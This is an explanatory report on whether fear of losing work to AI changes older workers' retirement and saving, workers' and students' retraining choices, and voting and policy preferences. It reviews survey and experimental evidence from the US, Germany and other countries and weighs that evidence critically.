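Buyouts make it even harder to separate retirement from job loss. In April 2026 Microsoft offered a voluntary retirement package to some American employees whose age and years of service added up to at least 70. Someone who accepted would probably call herself retired, even though her employer had started the process.

### Leaving work after 55

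The most direct evidence comes from Sanzenbacher, who followed workers aged 55 and over for a year each in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. He included people first observed between January 2014 and April 2025, except those whose year ended during the pandemic or included ChatGPT's release. He estimated how exposure to AI was related to leaving work before and after the release, controlling for education, pay and other characteristics.

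The table gives his results for one standard deviation of additional exposure, which is 18 points on the 100-point composite index he used.

| Status a year later | Difference before ChatGPT (percentage points) | Change after ChatGPT (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Not working, for any reason | −0.55 | +0.50 |
| Unemployed | −0.03 | +0.28 |
| Neither working nor looking for work | −0.54 | +0.28 |
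| Retired, by their own description | +0.11 | +0.02 |

Before ChatGPT, workers in more exposed jobs were less likely to stop working, and that advantage has now almost disappeared. The change is small: half a percentage point, or five more people out of work a year later for every 1,000 older workers. Only the increases in people not working and in unemployment are statistically significant, at the study's fairly lenient 10% threshold.

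The results fit layoffs better than earlier retirement. However, the estimated increase in people neither working nor looking for work is as large as the increase in unemployment, though less certain. Few of the people added to this group call themselves retired. Some may have lost a job and given up looking, and others may be ill or caring for relatives.

Some workers may have retired because of AI even though the overall change in retirement was tiny. If 5 workers in 1,000 retired early to avoid AI and another 5 postponed retirement because it had made their jobs easier, the overall change would be zero. Some of the newly unemployed may eventually retire too. Sanzenbacher cites earlier research he co-wrote showing that people who lose a job involuntarily often retire early.

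*Is AI Causing More Early Retirements?*, from AARP, the organisation for older Americans, goes further than these results. It reports that exposed older workers have become more likely to "quit or retire", and quotes Sanzenbacher as saying that people "just get out of town" to avoid learning AI. Some may do this, but the study can't distinguish workers who quit from those who were dismissed, and it finds almost no additional retirement.

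Sanzenbacher also used his model to predict how many people in particular jobs would be out of work a year later:

| Occupation | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% |
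| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |

The increase for programmers is more than a quarter, although they would still leave work less often than painters. The model applies one overall relationship between exposure and leaving work to every occupation, rather than estimating each one separately. It would therefore predict a large increase for programmers even if older programmers had kept their jobs and older accountants had not.

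Other events could also explain the change. Sanzenbacher notes that cuts in government research spending may have hit exposed jobs especially hard, which would exaggerate AI's effect. A boom in AI start-ups could instead have hidden some of the effect by creating jobs for people such as data scientists. Technology companies' layoffs in 2023 are another possible cause, since programmers and web developers are near the top of his index. Year-by-year results, which he doesn't report, would help show whether departures peaked with those layoffs or kept rising as AI improved.

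Figures for all older workers can't show whether AI is leading them to retire earlier. S&P Global reported in August 2026 that the share of older Americans working or looking for work was falling, after rising for decades. But that share would probably be falling even without AI, because the large generation born after the Second World War is moving into its seventies.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data to mid-2026, finds that the full-time workforce in exposed occupations has become older. This is evidence against a mass departure of older workers, but it is compatible with the small increase that Sanzenbacher found, because a drop in the number of young workers also makes a workforce older. The study estimates that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure. If an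 occupation has 25 workers under 30 and 75 older ones, and two of the young workers and one of the older ones leave, the older group's share still rises from 75% to just over 76%.

### Less early retirement in Europe

A European study seems to suggest the opposite. Casas and Román (2024), in *The impact of artificial intelligence in the early retirement decision*, followed 17,573 people aged 50 to 66 in 24 countries between 2004 and 2016 and recorded who retired before the official age. They scored each occupation on how much the AI relevant to it had advanced from 2010 to 2015, and on how much experts expected AI to affect it.

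Workers in occupations that scored high on both measures were about 12% less likely to retire early than those in occupations that scored low on both. The average chance of early retirement was 5.3% a year, so the difference is roughly two-thirds of a percentage point. When Casas and Román considered each measure separately, they found less early retirement only among workers with higher education. They suggest that AI may reduce stress and physical strain, make it easier to work from home, and raise productivity and pay.

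Those explanations are plausible, but the study ended six years before ChatGPT's release, and most participants had probably never used AI at work. Its exposure scores may instead identify jobs that people can comfortably do for longer. During the study, 61 of 125 toolmakers retired early, compared with 58 of 192 accountants, but accountants might stay in their jobs longer for reasons unrelated to AI. Casas and Román controlled for health, education, industry and finances, but not for how physically demanding each occupation was. Adding education to the analysis halved the estimated effect, from about 20% to 10%, so the estimate depends heavily on who does these jobs.

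Casas and Román's result is similar to what Sanzenbacher found for the years before ChatGPT, when older Americans in exposed jobs were also less likely to leave work. Sanzenbacher then tested whether the pattern changed after generative AI arrived. Casas and Román's data end in 2016, so their study is not evidence against his finding for the later period.

### What computers did to older workers

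The spread of office computers is a better guide to how older people respond when they have to learn a new technology. *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2021) studied American workers between 1984 and 2017. When computers reached an occupation, older workers often knew less about them than younger colleagues did. Where this gap was large, wages fell and more older workers left the labour force. Women and workers with mid-level skills were the most affected.

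According to NBER's *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (2021), limited computer skills raised older workers' retirement rate by more than one percentage point a year. The effect began to fade after 2000, as people who had used computers for much of their careers approached retirement.

A 2003 study by the economist Leora Friedberg, which Sanzenbacher cites, as do Casas and Román, found that people who used computers at work tended to retire later than those who didn't. The two findings are compatible. Spreadsheets could make a bookkeeper who had mastered them worth more to her employer at 62, and a colleague who had avoided them worth less. Some of the difference may also exist because people who intend to keep working have more reason to learn computer skills.

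Suppose learning a new system would raise a worker's pay by $2,000 a year, but she would need to gain at least $5,000 in total for it to be worth the effort. Learning it makes sense if she plans to work for ten more years, but not if she plans to work for two. Alexander Bick, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave AARP a similar explanation for why fewer than 18% of workers aged 50 to 64 use AI at work. But being close to retirement is a reason to avoid learning AI, not to retire earlier. With two years left, she could ignore AI and retire on schedule unless her employer insisted that she use it.

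AI may also be easier to learn than a 1980s computer, because people can give a chatbot instructions in ordinary language. Computers pushed older workers out of the labour force altogether, but in the early results for AI, the clearest increase since ChatGPT has been in people who are still looking for work. If people were leaving their jobs mainly to avoid AI, we would expect more of them to say they had retired.

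### What older workers expect

In the Federal Reserve's survey, workers nearing retirement were less worried than younger ones that AI would replace their job. AARP found in the summer of 2026 that 25% of workers aged 50 and over were concerned about losing their job for any reason within a year, down from 29% a year earlier.

Older workers' views of AI have become more mixed. The share who saw AI only as a threat was 29% in 2024 and 27% in 2025, according to AARP, and 24% in March 2026, according to the Miami Herald. The share who saw it as both a threat and an opportunity rose from 30% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. According to the journal Generations, 49% of older workers are interested in AI training, though only 12% have had any. Workers like the GitHub manager are probably not typical.

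Older workers' plans don't suggest a rush to retire. In AARP's summer survey, 46% of older workers expected to retire when they had originally planned and 20% expected to retire later. Among those delaying, 68% cited the cost of living. ThinkAdvisor's *Workers' Retirement Confidence Hits 9-Year Low* (2026), which covers the annual survey by the Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI) and Greenwald Research, reports that workers of all ages increasingly expect to retire later and to keep working in retirement. The main worries in EBRI's *2026 Retirement Confidence Survey Finds Americans Less Confident About Retirement* (2026) are Social Security, Medicare and rising costs.

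Rising prices could hide an effect of AI on retirement plans. If AI made a worker want to retire a year earlier but higher rent made her postpone retirement by two years, she would report a delay of one year. To find the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare people with similar finances who differ in how much they fear AI.

### Do people retire when they say they will?

Such a comparison would be useful because workers' retirement expectations have, on average, been close to what they later did. *Retirement Expectations* (Kézdi and Shapiro, 2023) used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50, in which full-time workers gave the percentage chance that they would still be working full-time after they turned 65. Three to eight years before that birthday, their average answer was 41%, and 41% of them did so. The average answer for working past 62 was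 58%, and 55% did.

This contrasts with Hendren's finding that older workers' estimates of their chance of losing a job are five times too high. One reason for the difference is that people largely choose when to retire, while employers decide whom to lay off. Another is that careless answers inflate the average mainly when the true probability is small. When it is near 50%, careless answers are about as likely to be too low as too high, so they mostly cancel out.

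Individual answers are less reliable than the average. Workers who rated their chance of working past 65 10 percentage points higher than their colleagues did were only about 5 points more likely to work past that age. Some of the error is noise. When the survey asked 444 workers about working past 70 twice in one interview, about half an hour apart, many gave different answers. Even so, after Kézdi and Shapiro adjusted for the weaker link between individual answers and outcomes, the answers to a single question predicted retirement better than a statistical model that used age, health, income, wealth and pensions.

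The form of the question also matters. When the same survey asked for a planned retirement age instead of a probability, only 24% of workers retired within a year of it, while 54% retired earlier. So people commonly retire sooner than they planned, with or without AI. In EBRI (2026), workers expected to retire at a median age of 65, while retirees had stopped working at 62. The two groups are different generations, so the gap doesn't show that today's workers will retire three years early. But nearly half of the retirees said they had left earlier than planned.

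In the same survey, according to the Miami Herald, 41% of people who retired early cited a health problem or disability, and 35% cited changes at their company, such as downsizing or a closure. The newspaper also mentions a 2018 Urban Institute paper, which found that about half of full-time workers in their early fifties later lose a job involuntarily. Employers were therefore ending many careers early well before generative AI existed, so a layoff that a 60-year-old blames on AI might have happened anyway.

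No study has yet linked workers' fear of AI to when they retire, and the evidence that this fear causes early retirement consists mainly of individual stories. Researchers have done similar work on other causes. Kézdi and Shapiro describe a study in which people whose health had worsened over two years lowered their stated chance of working full-time past 62 by about 4 percentage points. If the survey also asked about AI, researchers could see whether people who became more afraid of losing their job to it also lowered their stated chance of working past 62, and later whether they retired earlier.

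### Saving before a job loss

Fear of losing a job to AI could also affect retirement through saving. Economists expect people who think they may lose their income to save more while they still have it, which they call precautionary saving. If so, workers who fear AI would save more and might be able to retire earlier.

Survey answers suggest that AI leads older workers to retire later. For the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (2026), Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler used the same December 2024 and 2025 surveys as the bank's study of worry about AI. Workers who were worried about AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to agree with the statement "I expect to save a lower share of my earnings next year", after controls for income, age, occupation, recent saving and other characteristics.

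Workers over 45 who were worried about AI were 21 points more likely than unworried workers aged 45 or under to expect to save less. Age or worry alone made much less difference. The link between worry and expecting to save less was weaker among older workers who had used AI in their job, perhaps because they already had more savings or were more confident that they could find another position.

These estimates are imprecise. Only 116 of the 1,356 workers were worried about losing their job to AI, according to the Boston Fed's appendix, and about 44 of those (38%) were over 45. If a quarter of the 116 expected to save less, that share alone would have a margin of error of about 8 points, as large as the estimated effect. The 21-point difference is less likely to be due to chance, but the true difference could easily be half that.

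The question is also a poor test of precautionary saving, because it doesn't separate people who expected to save more from those who expected no change. If fear led 15 workers in 100 to save more and 8 to save less, the survey would identify only the 8. The survey also defined saving as money that people neither spend nor invest, so a worker who moved part of her pay from a bank account into a retirement fund might say she was saving less.

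Even a worker who prepares for a layoff might expect to save less over the next year. Suppose she normally saves $500 a month and expects to lose her job in six months. She doubles her saving to $1,000 a month and puts aside $6,000 before the layoff. If she then draws $2,000 a month from her savings for six months, she ends the year with $6,000 less than she started with. The Boston Fed similarly notes that the theory predicts more saving only if people don't expect to lose their job soon.

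Many workers who worried about AI may have had no money to spare. In 2025, 41% of all workers said they could no longer afford what they had bought the year before. Expecting to save less was more strongly associated with this loss of buying power than with worry about AI. Compared with people who had neither problem, those who could afford less but weren't worried about AI were 13 percentage points more likely to expect to save less. For people with both problems, the difference was nearly twice as large.

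If worried workers over 45 do save less, fear of AI could delay retirement for those who keep their jobs. In AARP's survey, 21% of retirees said they had first retired mainly because they had enough money, the same share as cited illness or disability. A 50-year-old who falls behind on her savings may have to work past 65. If she loses her job to AI at 60, she will have less to live on and may struggle to find another job, judging by how long older people take to find work.

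## Does expecting displacement lead workers to retrain?

A 62-year-old who expects AI to take her job can consider retiring, but a 35-year-old has to stay employable for another thirty years. Fear might lead the younger worker to train more, so that her employer keeps her or another one hires her, or to train less, because she sees little point in getting better at work she expects AI to do soon.

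Whether expecting displacement leads workers to retrain should depend on what the training is for. A course for the current job may not pay for itself if the worker will soon leave, as when someone about to retire learns a new computer system. But the course might also protect her job. If a $3,000 course cuts a bookkeeper's chance of dismissal from 40% to 25%, and dismissal would cost her $30,000 in lost earnings, the protection alone is worth $4,500.

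Retraining for a different occupation becomes more attractive as the risk of dismissal grows. If retraining costs $12,000 and saves a worker the full $30,000 she would lose if dismissed, it pays for itself once her chance of dismissal exceeds 40%. Workers who are moderately afraid of dismissal should therefore favour courses for their current job, while those with stronger fears should favour changing occupation.

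In a survey of German workers reported in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023), the more of their occupation's tasks people thought machines could do, the more interested they were in retraining for another occupation. They were also more likely to plan further training for their current line of work, but only up to a share of about 50% of tasks. Above that, their interest in such training fell.

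### Telling workers how automatable their jobs are

These are only correlations, but the survey also included an experiment. In May and June 2022, 3,012 employed Germans estimated what share of their occupation's core tasks machines could already do. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group of them the official estimate for their occupation, from the same source Brüll and colleagues later used with tax advisers.

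About two-thirds of workers guessed too low, and only 11% were within five points. Workers in highly automatable occupations were furthest off, because their guesses were only slightly higher than everyone else's.

| | Occupations with at least 50% of core tasks automatable | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' median guess | 30% | 20% |
| Median official estimate | 75% | 25% |
| Average stated chance of further training within two years, without the information | 37.6% | 44.1% |
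| Effect of the information | +4.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Average stated chance of retraining within two years, without the information | 25.6% | 28.8% |
| Effect of the information | +5.2 points | +1.5 points |

Neither effect in the right-hand column is statistically significant. Once informed, workers in highly automatable occupations were also willing to give up another 2.6% of their pay while on a course. Uninformed workers across all occupations were willing to give up 9.6% on average. The information had no clear effect on people over 60, who have little time left to benefit from new skills.

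The information may have worked better in highly automatable occupations than in others, but this is less certain. The difference between the two groups is no longer statistically significant once Lergetporer and colleagues adjust for the number of outcomes they tested.

The information also made workers in these occupations more worried that technology would replace many of their tasks and that their jobs would soon disappear. This worry may not be why they became more willing to train. They also expected to use computers more and to do different tasks, which would be reason enough to take a course.

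The survey took place before ChatGPT's release, and the official estimates reflected the technology of 2019. They counted 100% of the tasks of people who clean machines and industrial plant as automatable, though a language model can't do that work. But German workers were still underestimating automation two years after ChatGPT's release. For *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility*, Heß and Miano (2026) asked 4,506 full-time employees aged 20 to 50 a similar question, starting in November 2024. On average, the employees thought machines or AI could do 28% of their tasks, about half the official figure.

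### From intentions to courses

The workers surveyed in 2022 were probably too optimistic about how much training they would do. Without the information, they put their chance of taking a course of at least 120 hours within two years at 41% on average. Yet companies provide 72% of further training in Germany, and their courses last 29 hours on average. If many workers who intend to take a long course never do, a five-point rise in the average stated chance may produce a much smaller rise in enrolment.

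The researchers came closer to measuring behaviour when they offered everyone more information about courses and funding at the end of the survey. Only 39% accepted, and workers who had been told how automatable their occupation was were no more likely to accept than the others. Most workers already thought training was a good way to cope with a changing economy. Their obstacles were money (45%), lack of employer support (45%) and time (35%), and learning that a job is automatable doesn't remove any of these.

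Another experiment, by Golin and Rauh, had only limited effects even on intentions to retrain, according to Brüll and colleagues. In an interview in PrometAI's *The Economics of Transparency in Talent Markets*, Christopher Rauh calls retraining "a jump into the void" because it takes time and money and people don't know what job they will find afterwards. A worker may be sure that AI threatens her job but not know whether the next one would be safer. The German results support him on this, since informed workers did not choose less automatable occupations when asked what they would retrain for.

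Newer experiments still don't measure enrolment. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, measures willingness to learn new skills and how much time people plan to spend on it. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, from June 2026, records whether participants opt in to "upskilling". Opting in is better evidence than a stated intention, but someone who opts in may never start a course. To settle the question, researchers would need to give workers information about AI and then check college or training records a year or two later.

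Enrolment records would miss a lot of learning, though. In a survey by the workforce nonprofit JFF (2026), 62% of people who wanted to use AI more planned to experiment on their own and 53% planned to watch tutorials or take informal courses. Only 25% planned to take a free course from a local organisation.

### What AI training is worth to workers

American workers show more interest in AI training than willingness to pay for it, according to *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post by Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. In their November 2025 survey, about 38% of workers said training in AI tools was important to them, but only 15.9% had an employer that offered any.

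Workers seem to be interested in training mainly because it would help them do their jobs, rather than out of fear. Of those who thought training important, 68% said it would make their job easier and 57% said it would make them more productive. The reason closest to fear, that nearly all future jobs will involve AI, was given by 39%, or about 15% of all workers.

Workers without access to training also said how much of their salary they would give up for an identical job that provided it. The average was 11.4%, but 61% would give up nothing. Another 20% would give up no more than 10%, so the remaining 19% must have offered about half their salary on average. Hardly anyone would really accept such a large cut, so a minority of careless or confused answers probably inflates the average, as with estimates of job loss. The median of zero is a better guide.

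Workers who already had access said they would need 24.2% more pay, on average, to take an identical job without it. The researchers suggest this may be because people dislike losing a benefit they have, or because AI is more useful in jobs where employers teach it. People without degrees would pay more for access than graduates would, though they use AI much less at work. That could reflect greater fear of falling behind, but the post doesn't compare willingness to pay with workers' expectations of their own displacement.

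### Employers' training plans

Lack of employer support was one of the German workers' main obstacles to training, so employers' beliefs about AI may affect training as much as workers' beliefs do. In the experiment with tax advisers at 1,736 firms, information about automation raised the share of firms planning automation-related training for staff from 76% to about 81%.

Plans for specialised training, such as technical courses and certificates, rose by only 1.7 points, and plans for general education hardly changed, so it isn't clear what most of the additional training would be. Firms that revised their beliefs were more likely to expect new tasks in writing instructions for AI (up 4.8 points), legal technology (3.9 points) and checking quality (2.8 points).

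These are also intentions, and three-quarters of the firms had such plans anyway. But they are consistent with a New York Fed survey of American businesses in Liberty Street Economics (2026), which found that retraining staff remains the main way firms are adjusting their workforces to AI, and that layoffs are uncommon. Employers may therefore be behind much of the training that workers do because of AI, whether or not those workers fear for their jobs.

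### Students' choice of subject

Changing fields costs students less than workers, since a 19-year-old who switches from computer science to nursing gives up no salary. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the think tank EIG, cite a Lumina Foundation-Gallup poll in which 42% of bachelor's students said they had reconsidered their degree because of AI and 16% said they had changed their field. The pollsters didn't ask which way they moved, so some may have switched towards AI.

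The clearest change is in computer science. According to enrolment records from the National Student Clearinghouse (2026), the number of students in computer and information sciences fell by 8.4% at four-year institutions and 11.2% at two-year ones between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Undergraduate enrolment in health professions rose by between 6% and 7%.

Researchers disagree about whether students are avoiding exposed subjects in general. A Goldman Sachs analysis covered by Fortune (2026) found a statistically significant shift away from them in 2025–26, with no such pattern before 2024–25. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that enrolment in the most exposed degrees was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in subjects such as engineering exceeded the fall in computer science.

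Much of the disagreement seems to be about engineering. Eckhardt and Goldschlag classify engineering as highly exposed, using β scores for the jobs that graduates usually take, while Fortune presents its growth as part of the move away from AI. The period also matters, because Eckhardt and Goldschlag's own data show slower growth in more exposed degrees between 2024 and 2025 alone, though that trend narrowly misses statistical significance.

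AI isn't the only possible reason for the fall in computer science enrollment. KQED reports that the Clearinghouse also attributes it to a decline in international students after changes to federal visa policy. In autumn 2025, computer science enrollment fell most at graduate level, by 14%. Students also watch the job market, and technology companies had been hiring less since before AI could have been the main cause. Some students may therefore avoid programming because there are few openings, whatever they believe about AI.

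Recent graduates have mostly stayed in their fields. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that the share of young computer science graduates working in computer and mathematical jobs was less than one percentage point lower in 2023 and 2024 than before the pandemic. In *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, Yoder (2026) reports that some young office workers are moving into teaching, health care and the trades, but their stories don't show how common this is.

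### What workers know about other occupations

Retraining is unlikely to help workers who don't know which occupations would suit them. Heß and Miano asked their German respondents to name the two occupations most similar to their own, and only 32% named at least one of the ten that experts rate as closest. The respondents' similarity ratings for specific occupations were almost unrelated to the experts' ratings.

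Workers also overestimated how hard it is to change occupation. In about a quarter of the cases they considered, they wrongly believed they would need a licence, and in nearly as many they wrongly believed they would need to retrain. Some people who fear AI may therefore plan to take an expensive course, or give up on changing occupation, when they could already apply for the job.

The workers also seem to have been too pessimistic about pay, though not by much for someone displaced by AI. On average they expected to earn slightly less in the other occupations, whereas people who had made similar moves typically earned about 6% more. But people often change occupation because they have received a good offer, while the workers had to imagine having to find a job in the new occupation within six months, which is more like being laid off. People who changed occupation after a spell of unemployment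 gained only about 2% on average.

In an experiment in the same survey, Heß and Miano gave some workers facts about two similar, better-paid occupations. Among workers who received no information, the average chance of looking for work in one of them within a year was 14%. Facts about pay and vacancies raised it by 3.4 percentage points, as did facts about training and licences. A warning about displacement, given together with the share of automatable tasks in each occupation, raised it by 4.8 points.

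Nine months later, workers who had received only the warning were still 8.1 points more likely than the control group to say they would look. Effects from a few survey screens rarely last that long, but the estimate is probably based on about 80 people and has a margin of error of about 5 points. Workers who had received both the warning and the facts about training were less than 1 point above the control group. There is no obvious reason why those facts would cancel the warning's effect, so chance may explain part of the 8.1 points. Heß and Miano have linked the answers to employment records, which could eventually show whether anyone moved.

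### Earnings after retraining

Job-training records suggest that retraining can raise exposed workers' earnings, mainly when it takes them into less exposed jobs. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares workers whose training was funded by the main US federal workforce programme between 2012 and 2024 with similar workers who received only help finding a job. Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,000 more per quarter before 2020, and $3,000 more by 2022–2024.

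An August 2025 version of the study, with data to 2023, grouped trainees by the work they were aiming for. Exposed workers gained an average of $1,470 in quarterly earnings, but those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained about $1,040, or 29% less than exposed workers who sought more general skills. However, the researchers estimated that workers in 25% to 40% of occupations could earn more by moving into more AI-intensive jobs.

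A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, for people who had typically earned about $40,000 a year before training. Some of that gain may arise because caseworkers decide who enters a course and may choose people who are more motivated in ways the records don't show. The August version also included only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before and after the programme, so it couldn't show whether training helped anyone find work. Occupation codes were missing for 78% of training spells, though people with and without codes looked similar.

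The returns were highest when employers were short of staff. A new certificate may be worth much less when companies are hiring few people, as they now are in many office occupations. Returns could also fall if many workers retrained for the same jobs.

Most of the trainees had low incomes or had already been laid off. According to Harvard (2025), the most common exposed occupations among them were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. The trainees are not typical of all exposed workers. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that most exposed workers are in occupations whose workers have an above-average capacity to cope with losing a job.

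An unemployed clerk gives up little pay while she studies, but a clerk who leaves a $40,000 job for a year-long course loses a year's salary. She would need more than three years to recover it if she gained $12,000 a year from retraining, and ten years if she gained $4,000 a year, as exposed trainees did before 2020. If AI would never have taken her job, she might gain nothing. A worker who thinks she has a 20% chance of losing her job to AI can reasonably keep it, take a short evening course and leave full retraining until she needs it.

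## Does fear of losing work to AI change how people vote and what policies they want?

Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI can vote for a party that promises to protect their jobs, or to support them if they become unemployed, even if they can't afford a year of retraining. So far there is little evidence that many do. In a four-country survey from 2026, people who thought AI would replace them were about as likely as others to favour right-wing or populist parties. An experiment that reduced people's fear of automation did not change their policy views on average. American Democrats worry more than Republicans, but probably partly because people's politics shape how they see AI.

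### What robots did to voting

The main reason to expect a political reaction to AI is how people responded to earlier automation. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in 2021 that workers in Western Europe who were more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) cites three other works that link automation risk to radical-right voting. According to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, Donald Trump won new voters in 2016 by drawing on blue-collar anger about automation and globalisation.

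These workers' move to the right is surprising because people who expect to lose income would seem to gain most from left-wing parties, which usually offer more generous benefits. *What is Work For?*, by Julian Jacobs of Oxford University and Google DeepMind, reviews research in which generous welfare did not stop workers from turning to populist parties. One explanation is that benefits replace workers' wages but not their standing or sense of purpose. Another is that radical-right parties appeal to angry workers by blaming insecurity on immigration and out-of-touch elites.

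In experiments, however, learning about automation has had little effect. When Baobao Zhang told Americans about the threat of automation in a 2019 study, their policy preferences barely changed.

These findings are compatible because exposure can change votes without making anyone afraid of machines. Suppose a factory buys robots. A welder there keeps his job but loses his overtime, his son can't get hired, and shops in the town close. He may vote for a party that blames immigrants and still tell a pollster that he isn't worried about robots. His vote would show up in a study of exposure but not in a study of fear. A graphic designer who has read about AI may be very afraid even though nothing has happened yet to her pay or her town. An experiment that gives people information can make them feel more like her, but it can't reproduce the losses that the welder, his family and his town went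 through.

AI may affect different voters than robots did. Robots mainly replaced factory work, while exposure to AI is highest in office jobs, where more workers have degrees. Graduates are less likely to vote for populist parties, so the shift to the radical right seen with robots may not recur even if AI displaces many people.

### The same information, opposite demands

The most informative experiment is by Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*. In February and March 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany who had a job or were looking for one. They told a randomly chosen group that digital technology doesn't necessarily reduce employment, and cited a study of 17 countries in which robots had not reduced total hours worked.

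The message reduced worry about rising national unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect. Respondents then answered 15 questions about redistribution, poverty relief, unemployment support and programmes to help people into work. On average the message had no significant effect on how much they wanted the government to do. But the average hid differences between people who had started with different beliefs:

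| Belief about technology before the message | Effect on worry about national unemployment | Effect on demand for government policy |
|---|---|---|
| It will raise the value of human work | None | Fell |
| It will make little difference | Fell | Rose somewhat |
| It will lower the value of human work | Fell | None |

Demand for government help fell only among the optimists, whose fear of unemployment had not changed. The second and third groups became less afraid but did not want less help, which suggests that fear of unemployment was not driving policy demands. The optimists tended to favour free markets, so they may have taken the message as confirmation that the government needn't act.

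Arntz and colleagues suggest that the middle group may have seen the problem as more solvable because it looked less overwhelming. People may be more likely to support a training programme, for example, if they expect AI to eliminate a twentieth of all jobs rather than half. If that is right, frightening people about AI could reduce support for modest policies. However, the explanation is speculative, and the groups were fairly small.

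The experiment also tested general fear more than people's fear for their own jobs. The message hardly changed how much people worried about their own employment, so the experiment can't show what effect increasing that worry would have. It took place more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so respondents were thinking about robots and digital technology in general.

Arntz and colleagues also tried to measure behaviour. Every respondent entered a lottery for $1,000, or €1,000 in Germany, and decided in advance whether to donate any winnings to a food bank or to charities supporting digital education or poorer students. The message had little effect on donations. A second message, that robots had shifted work from less skilled to more skilled people, changed little, probably because almost 90% of respondents already expected automation to affect social groups unequally.

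People's views may depend more on whether the losses seem fair than on how large they are. Arntz and colleagues cite research by Jeffrey and Matakos in which people who saw the effects of automation as unfair tended to want more redistribution. In research that Chueri and Törnberg review, workers at risk from automation tend to support compensation, such as unemployment benefits, but not necessarily investment in skills. This fits the German workers who said that money and time kept them from retraining, since a 55-year-old who doubts that she would finish a course has more use for a benefit.

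### Fear and party choice in four countries

*What is Work For?* has more recent evidence on AI itself. Its Work Values survey covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. White-collar workers in the survey worried more than manual and service workers about being replaced. Google DeepMind, which develops AI, supported the survey.

Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most in their jobs: pay and benefits (26%), purpose (33%), community (23%) or status (17%). He then estimated how political views varied with the perceived chance of losing one's own job to AI, controlling for age, education, income and other characteristics. The table shows the difference associated with a perceived threat one standard deviation higher. The voting figures are approximate percentage points, converted from the published estimates, and the others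 are in standard deviations.

| Political view | Countries | Pay | Purpose | Community | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote for a right-wing or populist party | All four | +1 point | +2 points | −2 points | +2 points |
| AI will harm national politics | All four | −0.08 | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| The system is rigged for the rich and powerful | Britain | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
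| Institutions should be dismantled | Britain | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Prefers markets to redistribution | Britain | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.14 |

None of the voting differences is statistically significant. Averaged over the four groups, a one standard deviation increase in threat is associated with less than 1 point more support for these parties, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. By comparison, having a degree is associated with about 12 points less support.

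A weak average could hide opposite patterns in different countries, since an Indian programmer and a Danish clerk who fear AI may turn to different kinds of party. The estimates also imply that about half of respondents supported a right-wing or populist party, so the category must include large mainstream parties as well as radical ones. A shift from a conservative party to a radical-right one would leave the figure unchanged. The survey asked about voting intentions, so it doesn't show whether fear makes people more or less likely to vote.

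British workers who felt more threatened were slightly more in favour of redistribution. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only among those who valued community most, but the four estimates average about 0.07 standard deviations towards redistribution, which is unlikely to be due to chance. That average is about a quarter of the gap in views on redistribution between British workers in high-income and low-income households. Fear for their own jobs may therefore move people slightly to the left on economic policy without changing which party they support.

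The second row of the table shows that people who thought AI would replace them were less likely to think it would harm national politics, and all four differences are statistically significant. Many of these people don't seem to be afraid. Among those who expected AI to replace their job, between 44% and 54% of the workers who valued purpose, community or status thought AI would have a positive effect on the availability of work in their industry, compared with only 23% of those who valued pay. Some may already be planning to move to a better role.

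Expecting harm to jobs in one's industry predicted political views better. People who expected severe harm were far more pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, by 0.84 to 0.98 standard deviations in the three groups for which Jacobs gives figures. Part of this gap arises because people were rating AI in both questions, so someone who dislikes it will rate it poorly on both. But in Britain, people who expected harm to their industry were also more likely to say the system is rigged, in response to a question that didn't mention AI.

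In the control group of Arntz and colleagues, worry about national unemployment and worry about one's own unemployment were barely correlated (less than 0.1). A pollster who wants to predict political views should therefore ask about people's fears for their industry or country as well as for their own jobs. But political views may themselves produce these broader fears, and Jacobs stresses that he can't tell from his results which came first.

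### A guaranteed income

The Work Values survey also asked workers what guaranteed income, as a share of their salary, would persuade them to stop working. About 75% would stop working for their full salary or less, while 20% refused even 120% of it. For each standard deviation increase in the threat to their own jobs, workers required 2 to 4 percentage points less of their salary. On a salary of $60,000, that is $1,200 to $2,400 less a year.

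Workers who expect to lose their jobs may settle for less. A secretary who thinks her salary will stop in two years has reason to accept 70% of it for as long as that amount is guaranteed. But people who dislike their jobs would accept less anyway, and they might also be more pessimistic about AI.

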